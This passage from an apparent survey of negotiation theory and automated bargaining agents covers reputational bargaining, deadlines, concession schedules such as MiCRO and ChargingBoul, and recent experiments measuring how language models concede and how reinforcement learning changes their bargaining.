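Some participants did copy the stubborn types. Others opened with modest demands that fitted what those types wanted, which is also reasonable for someone who expects to meet one. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their stand-offs lasted longer. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of why people pretend to be stubborn more than the exact hazard it predicts. The conditions also favoured the model, because the experimenters controlled where the stubbornness came from, whereas a firm whose software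 meets an unfamiliar program has to guess how often such programs are truly inflexible.

### Deadlines that only one side knows

A party can also have a reason to hold out if the other side doesn't know its deadline. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied automated agents with private, firm deadlines, where either agent could make or accept an offer at any moment. They found only one equilibrium outcome, in which both agents wait until the earlier deadline and the agent with that deadline then gives the other everything.

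Suppose the seller of the generator must stop after round 20 and the buyer after round 30. Neither concedes for 20 rounds, and then the seller accepts $600. If the buyer's deadline had been round 12, the buyer would have paid $1,000.

Rational agents never agree on a price between the two extremes, because making an offer reveals weakness. If the seller proposes $800 in round 5, the buyer can infer that the seller's deadline is probably early and that waiting will bring a lower price. If the buyer accepts, the seller learns that it conceded too much and could have outlasted the buyer.

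Unlike in Rubinstein's model, an agent's payoff here usually does not depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk. Even an impatient agent has to wait, because offering a compromise would only encourage the other side to wait longer.

This looks like a justification for Boulware rules, and their formula does come close to it. As the concession factor c approaches zero, a Boulware schedule becomes a single drop at the deadline. With c = 0.01, the dealer's program would still ask for $998 in round 19, one round before accepting $600.

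Yet the theory supports Boulware sellers less than the shape of their concession curve suggests. A buyer who waits out a rational seller risks reaching its own deadline first and losing everything. In the generator sale, both sides share an announced deadline of round 20, so a buyer who waits for the scripted seller's price to collapse doesn't take that risk. The small early steps of a Boulware schedule are also a mistake in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, where any offer suggests an early deadline and agents therefore have a reason to make none until the end.

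Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, combines deadlines with commitment types to explain why so many deals close just before a deadline. In the model, the parties are uncertain when the deadline will arrive, and rational parties imitate stubborn ones despite the risk of running out of time. Last-minute agreement can therefore be rational even when neither side follows a concession schedule.

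The split is much less extreme than in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. When commitment types are very rare and have fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which is $800 for the generator, however impatient either side is. In Abreu and Gul's model, which has no deadline, the price approaches about $666 as commitment types become rare, if the seller has δ = 0.95 and the buyer has δ = 0.99. Fanning finds that with the deadline, the outcome instead approaches that of alternating offers without commitment types if commitment types can follow more complex strategies than a fixed demand.

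A party can even benefit from losing track of the rounds. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) analyzes bargaining with a responder who cannot tell which round it is in. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it prefers, and the responder sometimes refuses in the hope of a better one. In the last round, the proposer may switch to the responder's preferred offer to save the deal, which reveals that the deadline has arrived. A responder who could count the rounds would lose this advantage, because refusing is rational only while it is unsure how much time remains.

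### A demand that rises with delay

Abreu and Gul's bargainers know each other's discount rates and the exact probability of every commitment type. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what a party can secure with far less information. The seller announces a posture, which is a path of demands over time. The seller knows only that the buyer is rational and assigns a probability of at least ε to the seller sticking to that posture. Wolitzky looks for the maxmin posture, the one that guarantees the seller the highest payoff.

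The answer is to demand a share of the surplus plus compensation for any delay:

γ(t) = min{e^(rt) / (1 − ln ε), 1}

Here γ(t) is the seller's demand at time t, and r is the discount rate of both parties. The seller starts by demanding 1/(1 − ln ε) of the surplus and raises its demand at the rate r until it demands all of it. The opening demand is also the seller's guaranteed payoff, which is about 30% of the surplus if ε is 1 in 10, 13% if ε is 1 in 1,000, and 7% if ε is 1 in a million. The guarantee falls slowly as ε shrinks because the seller can make up for a weak reputation by asking for less.

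To see why, consider the belief that would keep the buyer waiting longest. The buyer thinks that the seller, if it isn't committed, will at some random moment give up the entire surplus. If the buyer expected this to happen slowly, it would accept the current price. If it expected it to happen quickly, it would soon notice that nothing had happened and conclude that the seller was committed. The longest wait comes from the rate that leaves the buyer just indifferent:

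λ(t) = (r(1 − γ(t)) + γ′(t)) / γ(t)

The numerator is what the buyer loses by waiting, from both delay and the rising demand, and the denominator is what it would gain if the seller surrendered. For a posture that starts at u and grows at the rate r, the formula simplifies to λ(t) = r/γ(t). When the demand is lower, the buyer will wait only if the seller is likely to surrender sooner, so each refusal is stronger evidence of commitment.

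The buyer becomes certain that the seller is committed after T = −ln(1 + u ln ε)/r rounds. From then on it has no reason to wait, because the price will only rise. The seller's demand reaches the whole surplus after −ln(u)/r rounds. If the buyer becomes certain before then, it accepts while it can still gain something, and the seller is fully compensated for the delay. This happens when u < 1/(1 − ln ε), so the seller can guarantee itself any share up to that limit.

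With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the generator's price moves in the opposite direction from the dealer's:

| Rounds elapsed | Wolitzky's posture | Dealer's linear script |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $721 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $757 | $900 |
| 10 | $802 | $800 |
| 15 | $861 | $700 |
| 20 | $938 | $600 |

The rising price reaches $1,000 after about 23 rounds. No matter when the buyer accepts before then, the seller's gain is worth $121 when discounted to the start of the negotiation. The buyer's gain shrinks from $279 towards zero as the price rises, so waiting never passes the growth-rate test.

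This posture is still exploitable by the benchmark applied to the scripts, since a buyer who accepts immediately earns more than its Rubinstein share of $195. The seller concedes the extra amount because it does not know what the buyer believes. Its guarantee of $121 is still higher than the $93 that the best Faratin schedule earned against a patient buyer in a 20-round sale, although Wolitzky's game has no deadline. Depending on the buyer's beliefs, the seller could earn anything from $121 to nearly the full $400.

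The increase in price accounts for most of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the seller's best constant demand is a price of about $699, which guarantees only $46. A buyer could refuse that price for almost 15 rounds before becoming convinced, and the seller would receive nothing for the delay. When ε is very small, the rising posture guarantees about 2.7 times as much as a constant one.

Wolitzky found no earlier bargaining model that predicted such a posture, but compares it to familiar demands. In most US states, defendants in injury and similar civil cases must pay interest on damages for the period before judgment, and striking unions sometimes ask to be paid for the days they were on strike.

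The seller's posture stays the same if the buyer may also be committed to an announced posture. A 10% chance of this lowers the seller's guarantee by a tenth, to about 27% of the surplus, because a committed buyer may insist on taking everything. The guarantee also depends on the two sides' relative patience, and it approaches the whole surplus as the seller becomes much more patient than the buyer.

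### What a trained agent may not believe

A learned buyer can behave as if it held these probabilities without representing them explicitly. If a network like Chang's trained against a mixture of committed sellers and rational imitators, it could learn from experience, without applying Bayes' rule, that a seller still asking for $840 in round 20 is unlikely to move.

A buyer that has met only clock-driven sellers expects a price cut after a long series of refusals, because every firm seller in its training eventually became generous. Wolitzky's guarantee holds only if the buyer assigns a probability of at least ε to the seller sticking to its posture. This buyer may in effect assign zero, and it has never seen a price that rises over time. If so, the theory guarantees the seller nothing, and the buyer might accept $721 at once or wait for a price cut that never comes.

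Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that two agents trained together will settle at the concession rates in Abreu and Gul's hazard formula. In equilibrium, a rational party earns the same whether it gives in now or a few rounds later, so an agent trained to maximize its own earnings has no reason to choose a 10% chance of conceding per round over 5% or 20%. The 10% rate is right only because it keeps the other side indifferent. If one agent drifts to 5%, the other does better to give in at once, and the first then has a reason to stop conceding altogether.

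Sandholm and Vulkan's result likewise depends on how each side interprets an offer. Their buyer refuses $800 because it infers that a seller who offers a compromise is running out of time. A learned buyer would infer this only if early compromises in its training had usually come from sellers with early deadlines. If they had come from Conceder scripts with plenty of time left, the buyer might still learn to wait, but it would be responding to the script's formula rather than to evidence of a deadline. A rational seller with a late deadline could outlast that buyer.

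## Concession rules that are harder to exploit

A buyer with δ = 0.95 who knows the dealer's linear formula leaves the dealer with about $4 of the $400 surplus. The equilibrium strategies in the previous section would prevent this only if the buyer held particular beliefs, which the dealer can't choose. Designers have mostly tried simpler fixes. They compute the prices from an estimate of the buyer, make each concession depend on the buyer's last move, add random noise to the prices, or withhold the final price cut from buyers who never raise their offers.

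### Schedules computed from beliefs

Baarslag and colleagues derived their house seller's prices by working backwards from its last offer. Put the price on a scale from 0, the seller's reservation price, to 1, its opening price, and suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in between. An offer of x then has a 1 − x chance of acceptance. If the offers still to come are worth U on average, offering x is worth

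x(1 − x) + xU

This is highest at x = (1 + U)/2. For the last offer U = 0, so the seller should ask for 0.5, which is worth 0.25 on average. With two offers left, U = 0.25 and the seller should ask for 0.625. Repeating the step gives each price from the one that follows it:

B(j+1) = 1/2 + B(j)²/2

Here B(j) is the price to ask with j offers left, and B(j)² is the seller's expected gain. The minimums that Baarslag and Hindriks calculated for a buyer facing random offers follow the same sequence.

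For the generator, 20 such offers fall from $968 to $800. The buyer cannot exploit this schedule at any discount factor, because the buyer never gets more than half of the surplus, and gets that half only in round 20. The buyer still does best to wait, since the price falls fastest at the end. If both sides have δ = 0.95, the delay reduces the value of each side's half to $72. A linear script that stopped at $800 would earn the dealer about the same, so the protection comes almost entirely from the schedule's final price rather than its shape.

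Stopping at $800 loses sales. If a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $600 and $1,000, half of buyers would pay more than the dealer's minimum but less than $800, and the dealer turns them away.

The derivation also ignores what the seller could learn about a buyer's limit from each refusal. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their seller therefore expects too much, and that the error grows with the number of offers. With ten offers it expects 0.74 of the range, although a seller who knew every buyer's limit exactly would average only 0.5. Against buyers who take the first price within their limit, the ten-offer schedule earns about 0.35. A seller who learned from each refusal would space its ten prices evenly and earn about 0.45 against the same buyers. But its last price for the generator would be $636, so a patient buyer would gain much more by waiting, at the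 seller's expense.

Baarslag and colleagues tested their schedule against the acceptance rules of six programs, including the top three agents from the 2012 competition. It earned significantly more than the six programs did as sellers, at every length tested from 1 to 100 rounds. Its lead was largest when the seller could make only one offer, where the other programs often asked for too much and lost the deal. The experiment discarded the opponents' counter-offers, and none of the opponents had trained against the schedule, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against buyers who learn to wait.

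### Planning with a backup

Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, extended the method to any list of possible deals. The program needs an estimate of how likely the other side is to accept each one. They proved that whichever deals the program proposes, it should propose them in decreasing order of value to itself. The order of two neighbouring offers matters only if the other side would accept both, in which case the program does better by making the more valuable one first.

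The algorithm builds the list one deal at a time, adding whichever deal raises the expected gain most. It stops when the loss from another round would exceed the gain, then sorts the list. This greedy method finds the best list as long as the loss from each extra round is at least as large as the loss from the one before. When the two sides divide a pie into 100 slices, each offer after the eighth adds less than 0.01 to the expected gain.

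Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, added a reservation value to the calculation. In their example, Bo and Ace are choosing a restaurant. Bo values Italian food at 0.5, sushi at 0.9 and fast food at 0.3, and thinks Ace would agree to them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. With time for only one proposal and nothing to fall back on, Bo should suggest fast food, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, compared with 0.18 for sushi.

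Now suppose Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2. Sushi is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and fast food only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29. The same arithmetic extends to two proposals:

| | Nothing to fall back on | Freezer meal worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | Fast food (0.27) | Sushi (0.34) |
| Two proposals | Sushi, then fast food (0.40) | Sushi, then Italian (0.44) |

The backup makes Bo concede less and dinner with Ace less likely. A backup works the same way for the dealer. If someone else has a standing offer of $700 for the generator, the house seller's formula raises the dealer's last price from $800 to $850.

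All these plans depend on the acceptance probabilities. In the 2015 tests of the greedy algorithm, every agent knew the opponent's true probabilities, but only the greedy agent made optimal use of them. With 1,600 possible deals and 15 rounds, it averaged 0.95, while three competition winners and a linear script averaged 0.85 to 0.89. With 27 possible deals, it and its best rival both averaged 0.88. The opponent had fixed in advance which deals it would accept, so it never refused a good offer in the hope of a better one. A buyer that does refuse good offers for this reason makes the probabilities wrong, and if it knows the seller's beliefs, it can compute the seller's whole list of offers.

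### Matching the other side's moves

Rules that imitate the other side's concessions take away the reward for waiting, though tit for tat gave poor protection in Chang's tests when it traded the wrong issues. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) introduced a simpler responsive strategy called MiCRO, which ranks all possible deals by their value to itself and starts with the best. It moves one place down the list only if the other side has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the next deal it would be willing to propose.

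Suppose the generator's price must be a multiple of $20 between $600 and $1,000, and the dealer uses MiCRO. A buyer that repeats $600 gets only one concession, to $980. To bring the price down to $800, the buyer has to make ten different offers, from $600 up to $780. Any new offer after that is at least $800, and the dealer accepts it. As long as the buyer may not lower its offers and delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, $800 is the best price it can get. A buyer that also uses MiCRO gets this price, so the two strategies are best replies to each other.

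de Jonge (2022), in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, reports a proof that the strategy is optimal in certain kinds of negotiation, under mild assumptions about the opponent. The generator example shows why assumptions are necessary. If the buyer may lower its offers, it can start at $960 and come down by $20 a turn, always staying just below the price at which the dealer would accept. Each offer is new, so the dealer keeps conceding and asks for $620 in round 20. The buyer has then reproduced the result of waiting out the clock. The freight tournament's protocol rules this trick out, because de Avila-Armenta and colleagues treated any offer less generous than the previous one as a forfeit.

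A buyer can also make offers that give up nothing. If the list of permitted prices starts at $400, the buyer can make ten different offers below the dealer's minimum. The dealer answers each with a real concession, and the two then meet at $700. A dealer can prevent this by counting only offers it could accept. The weakness is harder to remove when a deal covers several issues, because a buyer who doesn't care about the delivery day can make five different offers at the same price by changing only the day.

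MiCRO uses no learning and no model of its opponent, yet it outperformed the strongest participants from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions. The 2022 analysis presents this mainly as evidence that the test scenarios are too simplistic for further use. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) have since extended the strategy to more than two parties in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*. In the freight market, by contrast, carriers that modelled their counterparts or learned their offers did better than those using simple rules. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues see no contradiction, because rivals in their market compete for the same loads, which makes it difficult in a different way. They did not enter MiCRO itself.

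MiCRO gives up the ability to exploit weaker opponents in exchange for its safety, as de Jonge points out. Suppose the buyer is a linear script that raises its offer by $20 a round until it reaches $1,000. A dealer who refused to move could collect almost the whole $400 at the end. MiCRO matches the script step for step and settles for about $800.

### Random offers

Two prices without noise can be enough to identify a Faratin curve, and random noise prevents that. The freight tournament's most elaborate optimising program, OPT2, fits a line to its counterpart's past offers to predict what the counterpart will accept next, then finds the price with the highest expected value. When it plays a carrier, it calculates how far it could lower that price before the expected value fell by 5%, and picks a random price within that range. A simpler program, OPT, subtracts a small random amount. De Avila-Armenta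 and colleagues added the noise so that a counterpart who watched many negotiations couldn't easily identify the optimiser.

A tolerance of 5% allows more variation in price than one might expect, because expected value changes slowly near its peak. If the dealer can make only one offer on the generator, the best price is $800, but $755 yields 95% of the expected value at that price. A dealer who picks a price uniformly at random from the range $755 to $800 loses only 1.7% on average.

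The noise hides the exact formula within a single negotiation, but a buyer can still learn the average price from many sales. Prices drawn uniformly from a $45 window have a standard deviation of $13, so 100 sales are enough to estimate their average to within a dollar or two. A buyer deciding how long to wait needs only the average path, and a network trained on thousands of simulated sales would learn it without any special technique. In Abreu and Gul's model, random concession protects a party because its chance of giving in is too low for the other side to gain by waiting. Noise around a falling price doesn't remove the gain from waiting, because the average price still falls.

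Drawing offers at random from the window may even reward waiting a little more. The window extends only towards lower prices, and the tournament did not let a carrier raise its price again, so one low draw capped every later offer. If the best price stayed at $800 and the dealer drew six times from the same window, the lowest draw would average $762, compared with $778 for a single draw.

The tournament did not test the window separately. As carriers in the balanced market, OPT2 earned $84 per negotiation and OPT earned $80, but the difference is not significant, and the two programs also form their beliefs differently. No program adjusted its parameters during the tournament, so none could have built up a profile of a rival.

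There is some evidence that a program can learn to imitate OPT2 despite the noise. The researchers trained two programs on several hundred of OPT2's negotiations to imitate its offers. One of them, which also learned when to accept, earned $99 as a carrier and was statistically tied with OPT2. But the imitators had an advantage over a real counterpart, because they saw each negotiation from OPT2's side, including its price limits.

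### Withholding the last concession

*ChargingBoul* describes a program that randomises its offers and punishes opponents who don't move. Its demand follows a Boulware curve with c = 0.1 that ends at half its maximum value. The program draws each offer from an interval around that demand, and the interval becomes four times as wide by the deadline.

After each negotiation, the program classifies its opponent for their next meeting. It splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it splits that half again, and so on. An opponent that passes this test five times has made most of its new offers very late, and the program classifies it as Boulware. For the other opponents, it applies the same procedure to the average value of the offers. It classifies those whose offers barely improve as hardliners and the rest as Conceders.

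Against a Boulware opponent, the program lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3 near the end. In a typical case, its demand drops from 0.57 to 0.40 with 3% of the time left. Against a hardliner, the program keeps its minimum at 0.5, but the hardliner can still wait for the ordinary concession curve to reach that level. The hardliner's only penalty is therefore losing the further concession from 0.5 to 0.3, a fifth of the program's value range.

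An opponent that knew these rules could exploit them by repeating its earlier offers for most of the session and saving its new ones for the end. The program would then classify it as Boulware and give it the extra concession next time. A learned negotiator that met the program repeatedly might find this tactic by accident.

ChargingBoul came second for individual earnings in the 2022 competition, averaging 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. The organisers later reran the tournament because a rival had a bug, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It earned about 0.96 against Renting's learner, the most of any opponent tested. In separate tests by the developers of ANOTO, a reinforcement-learning agent, it came tenth with 0.62.

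These results don't show that punishing hardliners works. ChargingBoul also ranked first in a version of the rerun without the agents' learning mechanisms. If that version also removed its memory of past opponents, ChargingBoul won without being able to single out hardliners. Its late, noisy concession curve may account for most of its success.

Punishment also makes more sense in a tournament, which ranks agents against one another, than in a shop, where the dealer gains nothing from a buyer's loss. If the linear script rejected the buyer's $620 offer in round 19, the dealer would lose $20 and the buyer $380, before discounting. A single later sale at $800 would recover the dealer's $20, but only if the rejection changed how the buyer bargained. Impasses had this effect in Chang's self-play experiment because both networks were still training. A buyer that is no longer being trained would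 keep waiting, so the dealer would lose more sales.

### When two firm rules meet

The table compares four rules for the dealer, all with a deadline of 20 rounds. In the middle columns, a buyer with a limit of $1,000 knows the rule and plays the best reply to it, and both sides have δ = 0.95. The last column shows whether the dealer can sell to a buyer who will pay at most $700. MiCRO uses $20 steps between $600 and $1,000, and buyers cannot lower their offers.

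| Dealer's rule | Price | Dealer's gain after delay | Buyer with a $700 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear clock | $610 | $4 | Sale possible from round 15 |
| Conceder clock, c = 4 | $719 | $93 | Sale possible from round 7 |
| Optimised schedule | $800 | $72 | Impasse |
| MiCRO | $800 | $114 | Impasse |

MiCRO earns the most from the buyer who knows the rule, because that buyer can speed up the concessions by making offers and settles in round 11 instead of round 20. But the buyer with a $700 limit has only six different offers to make, which bring MiCRO's price down to just $880, so there is no sale. The clock-based rules do produce a sale to this buyer because they lower the price whatever the buyer does, which is also why the other buyer can exploit them. The best rule therefore depends on how many buyers have low limits and how many have learned to wait.

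Two agents that follow firm rules can also miss a deal even when the surplus is large. With $20 price steps, two MiCRO players agree on $800 in round 11. With $5 steps, the dealer is still asking for $905 in round 20, the last round, and the buyer is offering $695, so they fail to agree although both would gain from any price in between. MiCRO's small steps are far better suited to competitions, where agents often have time for thousands of offers, than to a 20-round sale.

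Optimised schedules can fail in the same way. Suppose the buyer will pay up to $900 and thinks the dealer's minimum could be anywhere between $500 and $900. The buyer's last offer is then $700, while the dealer's last price is $800. Each side calculates its last price by assuming that the other will accept any price within its limit. If that were true, they would agree. But if each refuses anything worse than its own next offer, as clock-driven programs do, they lose a surplus of $300. Two of Faratin's clock-driven programs would have made the deal by the deadline.

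## How language models concede, and what training changes

A language model negotiates without a preset concession factor. It may be prompted only to sell the generator for as much as it can. It then picks each price based on the conversation so far and habits learned from its training text. Those habits might resemble Rubinstein's strategies, or they might produce predictable concessions that a patient buyer can exploit by waiting.

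### Bargaining with stated discount factors

Rubinstein's theory assumes that both parties know both discount factors, and a prompt can state them. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using a game in which a supplier and a shop must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30 and sells in the shop for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the shop knows which. The sides alternate offers for at most ten rounds and earn nothing without a deal. The prompts gave the payoff formulas but no advice on what to offer.

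Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 240 times against a copy of itself. Because the buyer has private information, the benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side also considers what an offer reveals. Its predictions are still close to Rubinstein's. When the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, the benchmark gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, compared with 11% under Rubinstein's formula, averaged over who proposes first.

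The models' shares moved in the predicted direction, but only about two fifths as far as predicted. Buyers got 40% when they were the impatient side and 71% when the seller was, compared with equilibrium shares of 13% and 91%. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation explained by the experiment's design factors, but those factors explained only 15% of the total variation.

Results also varied by the company that made the model, although the equilibrium is the same for every model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, Alibaba's Qwen buyers averaged 70% of the surplus, Google's Gemini buyers 50% and OpenAI's buyers 40%. When the three companies' strongest models bargained with one another, Gemini-3-Pro did best in both roles. It typically opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, because it tended to respond to offers by asking for only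 slightly more than its cost.

Proposing first made almost no difference to the models' results. Buyers got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, which doesn't fit either of two theoretical calculations well. With known demand and no deadline, the first proposal is worth about 8 points under Rubinstein's formula, averaged over the four pairs of discount factors tested. Players who reasoned back from round ten would lose about 4 points by going first, because the other side makes the last proposal.

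The models' biggest departure from equilibrium was delay. In equilibrium, the two sides would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. The table shows the deals' discounted value as a share of the most the two sides could have earned together.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Models' rounds | Models' value after delay | Equilibrium value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 74.7% | 97.5% |
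| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 65.3% | 96.7% |

Impatient pairs settled sooner, but not by enough to offset their higher cost of delay. The flagship models took 3.25 rounds to settle, compared with 2.75 for the oldest and weakest group, though they also chose better quantities. One side could earn more by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini when the roles were reversed.

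Liang and Xu also removed discounting from both the prompt and the payoffs. The average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. Most pairs had settled by then, even though delay was now free and six rounds remained. The ranking of companies by buyer's share stayed the same. For these models, a discount factor seems to work partly as a cue to hurry, on top of a bargaining style they already have.

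A firm can put any discount factor in its agent's prompt, whatever delay actually costs the firm. In Rubinstein's model, a party gains if the other side believes it is more patient. As this predicts, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt when their true discount factor was 0.7. Buyers were less consistent. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine did better on average with a lower number in the prompt, perhaps because it made them settle sooner. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, $278 out of an average surplus of about $1,560. Luck inflates such gains because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings using the same negotiations in which they measured the improvement.

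Some of the older models also violated a more basic assumption of the theory, that nobody accepts a loss. In 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, one side agreed to a contract that would lose it money, despite an instruction to refuse such contracts. The flagship models never did this when negotiating against copies of themselves.

### Rubinstein's formula in a live competition

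If language models only roughly follow the equilibrium, a designer can use a formula to set the numbers and the model to write the messages. This approach suits a game in GLEE, a benchmark of economic games played in natural language. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe the game as alternating-offers bargaining over a sum of money, with a separate discount factor for each player, which the instructions present as inflation.

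*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that entered a competition based on the GLEE benchmark. The agent demands the Rubinstein share when the game has no known last round, and otherwise uses backward induction. The Rubinstein formula requires the opponent's discount factor, which the agent often has to estimate. It starts with ten candidate values, calculates what an opponent with each value would demand, and gives more weight to the values whose predicted demands are closest to the actual demand.

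This estimate treats a greedy opponent as a patient one. In one game, a single demand raised the estimated discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent conceded a lot in response. For an agent with δ = 0.9, that change lowers the Rubinstein share from 69% to 47%. An opponent could therefore gain by demanding a lot, however patient it really was. Arnold made the estimate respond more slowly to early offers and, in games without a known end, limited the agent's demands to between 30% and 70%.

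The agent finished 55th of 198 teams across all the games. Its bargaining rating peaked at 1,996, on a scale where 2,000 is the median. Arnold also ran it in simulation against 11 scripted opponents, with 400 bargaining games against each. It averaged 0.47 against an opponent that played the theoretical optimum, 0.27 against one that conceded quickly, and 0.03 against one that held an extreme position until the final rounds. Replacing the estimated discount factor with a fixed guess lowered the overall average only from 0.238 to 0.234. A small change makes sense for the clock-driven opponents, which have no discount factor to estimate.

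Some of the agent's safeguards create weaknesses that a learner could find. Games without an announced end stopped near round 100, so the agent accepts any positive offer from round 97 on. An opponent that loses almost nothing by waiting could hold out until then. In GLEE's separate price-negotiation game, which has no discounting, the agent concedes by Faratin's formula with c = 0.85. It also accepts a profitable offer that is repeated three times in a row. If the agent were selling the generator without knowing the buyer's limit, the buyer could apparently get it for $620 by repeating that price three times.

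The wording of the messages seems to have mattered little once a number had been proposed. Arnold sorted the messages by the moral value they appealed to, such as loyalty or fairness. In the bargaining game, opponents accepted between 12% and 18% of proposals, depending on the appeal. In the price negotiation, the differences between appeals were not statistically significant.

### Measured concession curves

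A buyer can exploit a language model only if the model's concessions follow a pattern. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for one in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers compared records of people negotiating this sale with 100 games that each of four small OpenAI models played against itself.

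A Faratin curve bends in only one direction, so it cannot describe a party that holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − k)

Here y is the offer in turn x, b is half of the total concession, d is the middle of the range, a determines how quickly the party moves, and k determines when. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. Their rigidity index is the fraction of the negotiation outside that steep part, so multiplying one minus the index by the number of turns gives the lengths in this table.

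| Negotiators | Median price | Turns | Buyer's steep part | Seller's steep part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 5.6 | 2.0 turns | 1.6 turns |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 turns | 2.1 turns |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 6.2 | 3.8 turns | 2.4 turns |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 5.3 | 4.1 turns | 1.4 turns |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 5.8 | 5.2 turns | 2.6 turns |

People made most of their concessions in a short burst. The model buyers spread theirs over most of the negotiation, while the model sellers conceded more like people. With so few offers to fit, a four-parameter curve can match almost any sequence, so the exact lengths of these concession periods mean little.

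In half of the models' matchups, the typical seller gave up the entire $10,000 surplus. But the buyer prompts that appear in Shah and colleagues' paper set the buyer's target at $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, so the buyers may have held to that figure because the prompt supplied it. People's prices were no less predictable, but they clustered around the midpoint.

The prompts also varied how urgently each side needed a deal. One version said that the seller wanted to sell "come what may" in a recession, and another said that the seller was in no hurry. With details of the house included, three models had the same median price in both versions: $232,500 for GPT-4.1-mini, $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini. The desperate o4-mini seller got more than the relaxed one, $235,000 compared with $226,300.

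These models are small and old, but their age probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the older models in the supply-chain experiment, and discount factors did shift the split in that group. A number in a payoff formula may affect how a model bargains more than a story about a recession does.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a larger comparison with stronger models, covering 15,000 negotiations among DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds, with no penalty for delay. The most successful model opened far above its cost as a seller and then conceded gradually, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures. Faratin and colleagues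 had found that scripted players lost many deals by holding firm, but a language model can hold out for a while and still concede when the talks are about to fail.

Bergemann and colleagues measure concession as the fraction of its remaining surplus that a party gives up each round. This lets the growth-rate test be applied to a language model. Suppose a seller gives up 20% of its remaining surplus every round. The buyer's offered share is then 0.20 in round 1, 0.36 in round 2 and 0.49 in round 3. A buyer with δ = 0.95 should hold out until round 8, when the offer reaches 0.83, and then accept, because the next increase is only 4%, too little to make up for another round's delay. Discounted to round 1, that deal is worth 0.58, well above the buyer's Rubinstein share of 0.487.

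A seller whose concessions shrink each round concedes early, like a Conceder script, and a learner could exploit it in the same way. The shrinking concessions would still look sensible to a person, and agents in Bergemann and colleagues' environment are even prompted to make "tapered movements" to signal their limits.

### Reinforcement learning with prices as rewards

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to negotiate as a buyer for products taken from Amazon listings. Its reward was the share of the surplus it captured, or zero if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. Each side could send six messages, and there was no penalty for delay.

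The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and software blocked any price below the seller's cost. Its concessions therefore came from the model's existing tendencies and a short prompt instructing it to get a high price. The buyer negotiated with it about 30,700 times over 60 training steps.

At first, the buyer opened near its budget. By step 12 it had learned to open low and was paying much less. Between steps 12 and 20 its offers became so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It raised its opening offers between steps 20 and 30, and the deal rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered them again, but this time the deal rate stayed around 90% and the conversations became longer.

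Chang's acceptance network followed a similar path, learning to wait, running past the deadline and then becoming more careful. Liu and colleagues instead explain the final phase as the emergence of sophisticated persuasion. In their example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid $56. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, said it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30.

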